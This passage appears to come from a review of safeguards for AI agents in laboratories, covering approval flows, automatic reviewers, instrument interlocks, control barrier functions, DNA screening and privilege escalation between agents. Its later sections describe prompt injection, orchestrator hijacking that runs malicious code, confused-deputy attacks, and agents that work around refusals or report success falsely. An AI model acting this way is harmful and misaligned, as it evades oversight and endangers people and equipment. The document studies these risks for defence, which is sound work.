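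The agent's longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed approval, work would have stopped at the first request. The agent identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and a separate analysis in the instrument maker's software gave the same result. Two wells produced no usable data, and the agent had flagged both as likely failures in sample transfer.

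The researchers later replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets. With a budget of eight or more injections, the agent always found the best well, typically at about the seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 on average. In the only campaign with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at injection 21. A budget may therefore affect how an agent works as well as how much it can waste.

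### A limit that changed without approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record without going through the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original limit allowed.

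This change did no harm because the person in charge wanted it. But the checks enforced whatever number the record contained, so any person or program with write access to the record could have raised the limit in the same way. Progent would have treated the increase as an expansion of the agent's privileges and required approval. The Toronto system needs a similar approval step for amendments, and its checks should compare the current limits with those the researcher approved.

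The budget also left out the 11 single injections that the agent ran before the researcher approved the campaign, though a budget meant to protect an instrument should count every use of it. These injections needed only the execution switch.

The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions until a person releases it, but to let a running injection finish. Nobody used it during the experiment, so it remains untested.

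### Consent tiers and autonomy based on evidence

InstrMCP, a system from physicists at MIT and two other universities, divides autonomy by type of operation. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*. The agent and the scientist share a notebook of runnable code that controls the instruments, and the scientist selects one of three modes:

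- In **safe** mode, the agent can only read instrument settings, databases and the notebook.
- In **unsafe** mode, it can also edit and run the notebook's code, which is how it changes instrument settings. The scientist has to approve each of these actions in a dialog box.
- In **dangerous** mode, the software approves everything automatically. The developers intend this mode for simulations and for experiments whose safe operating range is well known.

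A person must either approve each piece of code or let all of it run without approval, so a long measurement means either many dialog boxes or no oversight. Campaign approval like Toronto's would provide an option between the two.

In every mode, before the agent's code runs, a scanner checks it for patterns such as commands that open a shell, start another program or execute text as code. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the scanner against deliberate attacks and that a determined attacker could disguise the code. They rely on operating-system and container isolation for stronger protection. Because the scanner looks only for threats to the computer, it would miss a line of code that sets a damaging voltage on an instrument. Instruments therefore need their own physical limits.

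The researchers tested ten agent configurations on 37 tasks reconstructed from real physics measurements. All 1,850 runs used dangerous mode on simulated instruments, so they did not test how well the dialog boxes work. The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but 28–46% of those for analysing the data. A scientist may therefore catch more mistakes by reviewing the agent's conclusions and its next plan than by approving each instrument command.

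PegasusAI Studio, a web platform for running large scientific computations on shared clusters, bases increases in an agent's autonomy on its record. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it makes changes itself but asks before the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it never asks. The agent has the same privileges as its user at every level.

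Studio runs at "approve" by default. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it has to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because changes there could alter the agent's own permission settings. It also has to ask before submitting any computation to the cluster.

The developers' rule is "Autonomy must follow evidence." A type of action, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, can move to autopilot only after the agent has performed it reliably without human correction. To gather this evidence, Studio records each failed computation, whether the user asked the agent for help, and how the next attempt ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. This approach resembles the graduated autonomy that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025. But when the paper appeared, Studio had collected no feedback for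 evaluation, and the developers had not moved any type of action to autopilot.

The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. Even 300 correct actions in a row would suggest only that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time, and only if future cases resemble past ones. That is a poor assumption when an attacker is looking for a case the agent gets wrong. Studio's question also measures only whether a repair worked, not whether the agent damaged anything while making it.

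### Does human approval stop harmful actions?

All three systems can send risky actions to a person. The argument for doing so depends on four premises:

1. The person sees the request before the action happens.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person has time to consider it.
4. The person can refuse, and a refusal stops the action.

If all four premises are true, a harmful action should get through only when the person misjudges it or wants it. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, and it casts doubt on all four.

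Many permission requests never reach a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which is almost the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 involved automatic approval.

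People who are asked to approve an agent's actions may not review them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give no reason to expect that people in hazardous settings will be more careful.

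A request is hard to understand because prompts usually show a command and not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history because a file in the project defines "clean" differently. Better information may help. In the developer survey, people who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review.

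People have less time and attention for each request as requests accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic described an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that it compared them with. But the decline within sessions fits other evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub Copilot's agent approved 9.1 percentage points more of it over time. Better code could explain some of this, although people who reviewed several agents' work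 became more lenient towards most of them by similar amounts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts when tired or short of time. The study concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust. A system like Studio should therefore not count past approvals as evidence that an agent is reliable.

People rarely refuse an agent's individual actions, but they refuse its plans more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March 2026, while the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial, so a person who refuses a harmful action may have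 to recognise it again in other forms.

This favours asking people about fewer, larger decisions. A chemist who sees one card with the wells, method and budget can judge the work better than one who has to approve 20 separate injections.

### Automatic reviewers

A second model can review requests in a person's place. Anthropic's auto mode works this way, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default for most of its individual and team plans. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its equivalent for Codex reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. Actions that the sandbox already allows go ahead without review.

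Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The system ends a run after repeated denials, to discourage agents from persisting until the reviewer approves.

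This reviewer approved 99% of requests, a higher share than human users did. Because most requests are harmless, the approval rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer misses is a better measure.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human testers | One dangerous command per session | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% |
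| Auto mode, after improvements | Attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Auto mode, early version | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% |

The 81.0% miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of 253 actions in tasks where the user's request left unclear what the agent was allowed to change. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions. A reviewer that judges whether the user authorised an action has little evidence when the request is vague, and auto mode does not review edits to project files. Scientists also give vague instructions, such as "clear out the old runs", so the lower miss rates may not apply to laboratory work.

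Tests of prompt injection can also make a reviewer look more effective than it is. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of this result comes from the models' own resistance. Auto-review made a clearer difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

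Like people, these reviewers can be misled by a harmless-looking command. Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore runs each command in a sandbox without network access before the reviewer decides. It gives a second model a short report of the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

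Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks. In each task, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without a report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
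| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

This test ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so Anthropic's own version might do better. The last three rows make a more informative comparison because they use the same reviewing model. The reviewer prevented as much harm with predicted effects as with observed ones, but it still blocked most of the harmless tasks.

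Caper can reverse changes to files inside its sandbox, but a laboratory can't take back a sample after an instrument has injected it. A reviewer for instrument commands would therefore usually have to rely on predictions, and these results suggest that it might block a lot of legitimate work.

Automatic review also relies on the agent not trying to deceive the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They say Auto-review cannot guarantee security. Anthropic advises keeping human review for high-stakes infrastructure, although its own testers missed most of the dangerous commands. That advice makes sense if such checks are rare enough for people to take seriously. In the chemistry group, a chemist would approve each campaign and any increase in its limits,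 fixed rules would keep the instrument agent off other teams' trays, and an automatic reviewer would handle the analysis agent's requests to leave its sandbox.

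## Limits on instruments and other actions in the outside world

A command can have the right format and name a permitted tool and still cause physical damage. Suppose the chemistry group adds a heated flask to its equipment, and the heater accepts any target from 4 to 150 °C. A request for 120 °C is within that range, but if the flask is sealed and contains acetone, which boils at 56 °C, the pressure could burst it. The command doesn't include any information about what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the syntax-to-safety gap. In these laboratories, software chooses experiments and automated equipment runs them.

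The order of commands matters too. Lowering a pipetting robot's tip into a well, raising it, and moving it sideways are each legitimate, but a robot that moves sideways before raising the tip will hit the well.

A person or a reviewing model might catch some of these mistakes, but some processes leave no time for review. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which takes materials above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For such processes, the protection has to be built into the equipment. Engineers can limit the energy available to the process, or fit a rupture disk, which releases excess pressure even if all the control software has failed. They can also add an interlock, which blocks an action while a dangerous condition exists, whatever the agent intended.

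### Controls at the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues recommend that a device's firmware or the facility's control software enforce limits on travel range, speed and exposure time, and block forbidden combinations of instrument states. They recommend putting these checks in tool code only where neither is possible. An agent that can run code could bypass a check in one tool by opening its own connection to a motor, but a check in the control software covers every program that uses that software.

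The guidance therefore suggests a gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS, the software that controls the facility's equipment. By default, agents can see a named set of readings and settings through the gateway but cannot change them. Staff grant write access only to the settings that a workflow needs to change. Changing the agent's code cannot lift this restriction. The gateway can also log agents' commands and limit their rate, which slows an agent that is stuck in a loop.

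Agents should receive tools that carry out whole procedures. To take an image, an agent would call one tool with a location and a step size, and tested code would move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in the correct order. This avoids mistakes like the pipetting collision, because the agent never chooses the order. Direct access to single devices would remain available only for setup and diagnosis.

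Two legitimate programs can still interfere with each other, so every program that changes an instrument's state should use the same lock. Only the program that holds the lock can operate the instrument. The lock records its holder, expires safely if the holder crashes, and lets an operator revoke it. Requests outside the permitted range fail before they reach the hardware, and an operator can override the agent at any time.

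BAIT MCP, a tool server at the facility, uses a simple form of lock. It sends every request to the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that runs one measurement plan at a time. An agent can read a motor's position during a plan, but a command to move the motor needs the slot that the plan is using, so the server refuses it. This protects the instrument only from requests that pass through the server. The server cannot detect an operator moving the motor by hand or a second program with its own EPICS connection. BAIT MCP also never asks for approval, because its developers expect the harness to do that. If the harness has no approval step, the agent can move hardware without review.

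The accelerator that supplies the X-rays is harder to divide up because every experiment depends on it and it has a single control system, with a few million channels. Most agent access is read-only, and software checks each write against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. To measure the electron beam, for example, an agent selects a configuration and an existing routine runs the scan. The platform cannot yet settle conflicts between agents that need the same subsystem, but Du and colleagues say this has not been a problem while write access is so narrow.

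Lost connections can also lead an agent to repeat an action. If the chemistry group's instrument agent requests an injection and gets no reply, the instrument may still have run it, and a second request could waste a sample. The guidance tells developers to check the instrument's own record before resubmitting, and to treat a cancellation as complete only after the instrument confirms it.

These recommendations come from people who run the equipment, but they do not include figures on how many dangerous commands the controls have stopped.

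### PUDA: agents write protocols, drivers move hardware

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan et al., 2026) describes a similar division of work for self-driving laboratories. Engineers write a small program, called a driver, for each instrument. The driver exposes a fixed set of commands and hides connection details and unsafe internal operations. The agent combines these commands into a protocol. Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that it exists and has all the required inputs, with allowed types and values. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments, but the new version needs review and a restart before anyone can use it. No agent can rewrite a driver during a run.

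PUDA's commands are smaller than the tools the Advanced Photon Source recommends. Each does one thing, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. Small commands make it easy to see which step failed and let an agent assemble procedures that no engineer anticipated. But they also leave the order of the steps to the agent, so a protocol could pass every check on its individual commands and still drive a pipette tip into a well. A laboratory could reduce this risk by writing drivers with larger commands for its hazardous procedures.

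Laboratories have used PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements, but the paper reports no safety results from these uses. Ren, Tan and colleagues state that PUDA does not guarantee that every possible command is safe. They leave that to range checks in the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. They list as future work a simulator in which agents could test protocols first.

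### Limits that change with the state of the equipment

A fixed range is a crude limit for a heater, because full power is harmless in a cold flask but dangerous in one that is almost too hot. *Safe-SDL* addresses this with an operating domain, a control barrier function and a transaction that tests each step before running it.

The operating domain is the set of states in which the laboratory may operate:

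C = {x ∈ X : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Here x is a list of numbers describing the current state, such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. X is the set of all possible states, and m is the number of requirements. Each function cᵢ is zero or negative when the state meets requirement i, so C contains the states that meet all m requirements. For a flask that must stay at or below 80 °C, c₁(x) could be T − 80, where T is its temperature in °C.

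This set defines which states are acceptable but not how to stay in them. A flask at 79.9 °C meets the requirement even if it is about to overshoot. The control barrier function deals with that. It starts with a function h(x) that measures the distance from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The equipment's state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

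where t is time, u is the control input (here, the heater's power), f(x) is the change that would happen without any input, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of input. The controller may use only inputs that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. As the equipment approaches the limit, h has to fall more slowly, and at the limit it cannot fall at all. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

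When the agent requests an input u_AI, the controller applies u\*, the available input that satisfies this condition and minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², the squared distance from the request. The controller therefore leaves a safe request unchanged and alters an unsafe one only as much as necessary. If there are several limits, each limit j has its own function hⱼ, and the input must satisfy the condition for all of them.

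### A heater that cannot overshoot

The chemistry group's flask gives a simple example. Its temperature follows

dT/dt = −a(T − T_env) + bu

where T_env is the temperature of the room, a is the rate at which the flask loses heat, and b is the warming that one unit of heater power produces. If T_max is the highest safe temperature, the distance from danger is h = T_max − T. Since T_max is constant, h falls exactly as fast as T rises:

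dh/dt = a(T − T_env) − bu

Putting this into the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh and solving for u gives the largest power the heater may use:

u ≤ [a(T − T_env) + γ(T_max − T)] / b

The first term replaces the heat the flask is losing. The second allows some extra warming, which shrinks to nothing at the limit.

Suppose a = 0.01 per minute, b = 1 °C per minute per unit of power, γ = 0.1 per minute, T_env = 20 °C and T_max = 80 °C, and the agent always requests u = 4.

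| Flask temperature | Highest power allowed | Power applied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 °C | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70 °C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80 °C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At 70 °C, for example, the limit is 0.01 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5, so the controller cuts the request from 4 to 1.5. Without the controller, the flask would pass 80 °C in about three minutes. The controller slows the warming, so the flask takes about 23 minutes to go from 70 to 79 °C and never goes above 80 °C. At 80 °C the permitted power is 0.6, which balances the heat loss.

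The controller allows full power until the flask reaches about 42 °C. A larger γ would raise this temperature, to about 77 °C at γ = 1, which would heat the flask faster but leave less room for error.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics guarantees that a flask starting below the limit stays below it if the equation describes the flask correctly, the sensor is accurate and the controller reacts immediately. Real equipment meets none of these conditions perfectly.

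The equation above leaves out heat from the reaction. At 80 °C, the flask cools by 0.6 °C per minute with the heater off. If a reaction warms it by 1 °C per minute, the flask will keep warming towards 120 °C for as long as the reaction lasts, even with the heater off. A function h counts as a control barrier function only if every safe state has an available input that satisfies the condition. A heater can't cool the flask, so for this reaction no such input exists near the limit. The group would need active cooling or a rule that prevents the reaction from starting.

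A sensor error puts the flask's temperature off by the same amount. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the flask settles at nearly 83 °C while the thermometer shows just below 80 °C. Delayed readings are also dangerous. If the controller calculates a power limit of 1.5 at 70 °C and then receives no new readings, holding that power will take the flask past 80 °C in under 11 minutes.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the last problem with a design that blocks actions when safety readings are missing or out of date. The system monitors temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware throughout a run, including waiting periods. It triggers a safe response if the smallest remaining safety margin falls below a set value. The researchers state that developers still have to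 assess measurement error, delays and violations that occur between readings on the actual hardware.

Chemical measurements can also have errors that no margin covers. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Mass spectrometry could not tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was a second, independent method of measurement. Nobody was hurt, but a safety check that relies on knowing what is in the flask would have failed in the same way.

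### Testing a step before running it

The transaction in *Safe-SDL* is called CRUTD, after its first five steps:

1. **Create:** the agent submits the change it wants, and the system logs the request.
2. **Read:** the system locks the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo:** a digital twin, a simulation that software keeps matched to the real equipment, runs the entire change.
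4. **Test:** software checks every stage of the simulated run against the operating domain and the safe set.
5. **Do:** if the test succeeds, the hardware runs the step, and the system aborts it if readings depart too far from the prediction.

The system then confirms that the equipment has reached the intended state and releases the lock.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to speed up a reaction. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the step and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passes the test. Simulating the step first guards against a danger that a heater controller could not, because the catalyst would already be in the flask by the time the temperature started to rise.

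The approach borrows from databases, which can completely undo a failed transaction. Some laboratory operations, such as mixing two chemicals, cannot be undone, so Zhang and colleagues have engineers mark them in advance. The software can then require higher approval for these operations or refuse to retry them automatically.

The test is only as reliable as the simulation. Engineers can model well-known reactions accurately, but research agents often look for reactions that nobody has studied. For those, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious limits until experiments provide better data, so an agent would have less freedom when working on new reactions than on well-known ones.

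Control barrier functions are an established technique in control engineering, but there is very little evidence for this laboratory framework as a whole. *Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst case as a real intervention but gives no measurements from it, and leaves deployment results to future versions. In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues report a working control engine that sends commands to devices and logs them, but the safety gate is still a proposal and the hardware safety statistics are pending. A laboratory that wants protection today should rely on interlocks and limits in its controllers, and treat the simulation as an additional check.

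### Orders, payments and publications

Some of an agent's actions affect systems the laboratory does not control. The laboratory may be unable to cancel an order after the supplier ships it, and withdrawing a published dataset does not delete the copies other people have made.

As with instruments, limits on spending and publishing belong where the agent cannot change them. The chemistry group's literature agent is allowed to spend $50 a day on fees. The university can set that limit on the payment card, so that it holds even if someone takes over the harness. For publications, the agent can prepare the files, while only a person has the password for the account that releases them.

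A spending limit does not stop a cheap but dangerous purchase. *Safe-SDL* proposes turning legal rules into constraints that software can enforce, such as the maximum quantities of chemicals that a fire code allows. If a storeroom may hold 40 litres of flammable solvent and already contains 35, the purchasing system would block an order for ten more. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target and change and checking it again just before the action, so that a chemist's approval of one bottle does not cover a second order the next week.

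All these limits depend on the buyer, so they fail if the buyer is malicious, an attacker controls the laboratory's software, or a rule is badly written. A check by the supplier still works in these cases, because neither the agent nor its user can alter it. Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, checks incoming commands against the experiments it has authorised. Governments are starting to require checks by DNA suppliers.

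### DNA synthesis screening in 2026

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that developers produced screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. In 2024 a US government framework made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal life-science funding, but it relied on the companies' own statements that they complied. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

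The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening software with simulated attacks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

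The same rules apply to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Research agents need this kind of control because the machine checks the requested sequence itself, and the agent's explanation does not affect the result.

Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that lets agents order DNA therefore has a strong reason to restrict its purchasing system to certified suppliers.

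The policy has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article based on reporting by *Science*, relays further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. NIST may also lack the money to do its part on time.

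Legislation could close the funding gap. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, which FAI announced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have screening bills, and NTI wants them merged and passed early in the next Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that American rules on market access could lead foreign suppliers to screen too.

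Even a supplier that screens every order may miss something dangerous. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target for over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. AI design tools make dangerous sequences harder to identify because they can produce ones that do not resemble the known sequences on a screening list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible aid, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. It is a proof of concept and can help suppliers only with designs from tools that apply the watermark.

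## Privilege escalation between agents

Privilege escalation happens when an agent acts with more authority than its task requires or than its principal, the person or agent it works for, granted. The chemistry group's interlocks and supplier checks apply to every command, whichever agent sent it. But most of the group's permissions differ between agents, so an agent that borrows another's access can get around its own limits.

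*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes four forms of escalation known from Unix and Android. Each could occur in the chemistry group.

| Form | What happens | Case in the chemistry group |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical escalation | An agent gains a higher level of access | The analysis agent finds an administrator's password in a log and raises its own limit of 200 processor-hours |
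| Horizontal escalation | An agent gains access of the same level that belongs to someone else | The analysis agent opens another group's data on the computing cluster |
| Confused deputy | An agent with more authority uses it on behalf of one with less | The literature agent tells the instrument agent that tray 3 needs 24 more runs, and the instrument agent runs them |
| Pooled permissions | Two agents combine their access to do what neither could do alone | The analysis agent sends unpublished measurements to the literature agent, which types them into a web search |

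A check on each tool call can catch vertical and horizontal escalation, because the agent uses access it should not have. It can miss a confused deputy, which uses only its own permissions. The 24 extra runs would pass the group's four-rule policy, since the method and tray are correct and the day's total stays under 48. Pooling is just as hard to spot, and it can happen without an attacker. The analysis agent may only have been checking whether anyone had published similar values.

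### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The confused deputy got its name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recalls that the company's compiler, a program that translates code, recorded statistics about its own use. To allow this, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

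The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using for each file. The engineers considered having it check file names, but someone would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. They then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

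Hardy's preferred remedy was to use capabilities, references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

The instrument agent has the same problem as the compiler. It holds a key to the instrument queue and takes requests from others, but a call to run_method does not record who made the request. Using a language model makes this worse, because the chemist's instructions and the literature agent's message are in the same prompt.

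### Hijacked orchestration

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to the others and uses their reports to choose the next step. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that an attacker can take control of such a system through these reports. They put text resembling an error message on a web page. The agent that read the page reported the text as the result of its own work. The orchestrator trusted this report and directed the system to run a malicious program.

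The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The average attack success rate across models was 45–64%, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. Earlier prompt injection attacks almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the hostile program when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of hijacking trials.

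One agent's refusal did not always stop hostile code from running. In one trial, the coding agent refused to write the code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In other trials, the coding agent noted in a comment that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

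These models date from 2024, and recent ones resist injected instructions much better, so the rates are only of historical interest. The design is still weak because an orchestrator that tries to work around ordinary failures, such as a file that won't open, will also try to work around an agent's justified refusal. The component that runs code therefore needs an enforcement point that applies the same rules whichever agent makes the request.

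### A formal definition

Ji and colleagues define escalation by comparing what agents do with what the user's request needs. Let q be the request and T_q the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. Let T(a, i) be the set of actions that agent a generates at step i. An escalation has occurred if

there is a step i, an agent a and an action τ in T(a, i) such that τ ∉ T_q

An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including its arguments. The literature agent's message about 24 more runs is therefore an escalation as soon as the agent sends it, even if the instrument agent ignores it.

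The arguments in a tool call matter because an attacker can change one without changing the agent's plan. Researchers demonstrated this on CaMeL, whose agent plans before it reads outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message. The agent called the right tools in the right order but gave the attacker access.

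The definition is broad. If two databases would have answered the chemist's question and the literature agent searches a third, the extra search counts as an escalation. But the definition is too narrow to catch malicious requests. If a malicious house guest asks an agent to open the front door, opening it doesn't count as an escalation, because the request requires it. A separate limit has to specify what each user may ask for.

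From this model, the researchers derive five routes by which an attacker can cause an escalation:

1. A malicious user gives the agent hostile instructions directly.
2. A tool returns hostile text, such as a web page with hidden instructions.
3. The agent retrieves hostile text from a reference database that someone has tampered with.
4. Another agent sends a hostile message, which makes the recipient a confused deputy.
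5. An unverified agent from an outside supplier performs unauthorised actions itself.

The researchers combined the last two routes in a simulated smart home. A user installs a search agent with hidden instructions to request that the door be unlocked before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it sends its request to every agent in the system, and the smart-lock agent unlocks the door. A hostile web page could make a benign search agent send the same request.

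### Labels, paths and rules

The researchers' defence, SEAgent, records how information moves between agents and tools, and blocks sensitive actions that follow from untrusted sources. It relies on labels that people attach in advance and does not try to calculate T_q.

| Component | Label | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
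| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy | General, personal |
| Tool, database or agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

In the chemistry group, web search would count as an external, unfiltered tool that reads information, and run_method as a physical, highly sensitive tool that executes actions.

When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the first agent. Each tool call adds the tool and an arrow to it. A returned result adds an arrow back to the agent, and a message adds one from sender to recipient. If the literature agent searches the web and then messages the instrument agent, which tries to start a run, the graph contains this path:

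web search → literature agent → instrument agent → run_method

Before each call, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. In simplified notation, the main rule against prompt injection is:

```
DENY  a path from tool A to tool B
IF    A is external and unfiltered
AND   B writes or executes
AND   B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

This rule would block the 24 extra runs. The researchers tested SEAgent with three more rules. One blocks the email tool after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The other two block every tool above low sensitivity when the path includes an unfiltered database or an unverified agent. SEAgent checks the most specific rules first and allows any call that matches no rule.

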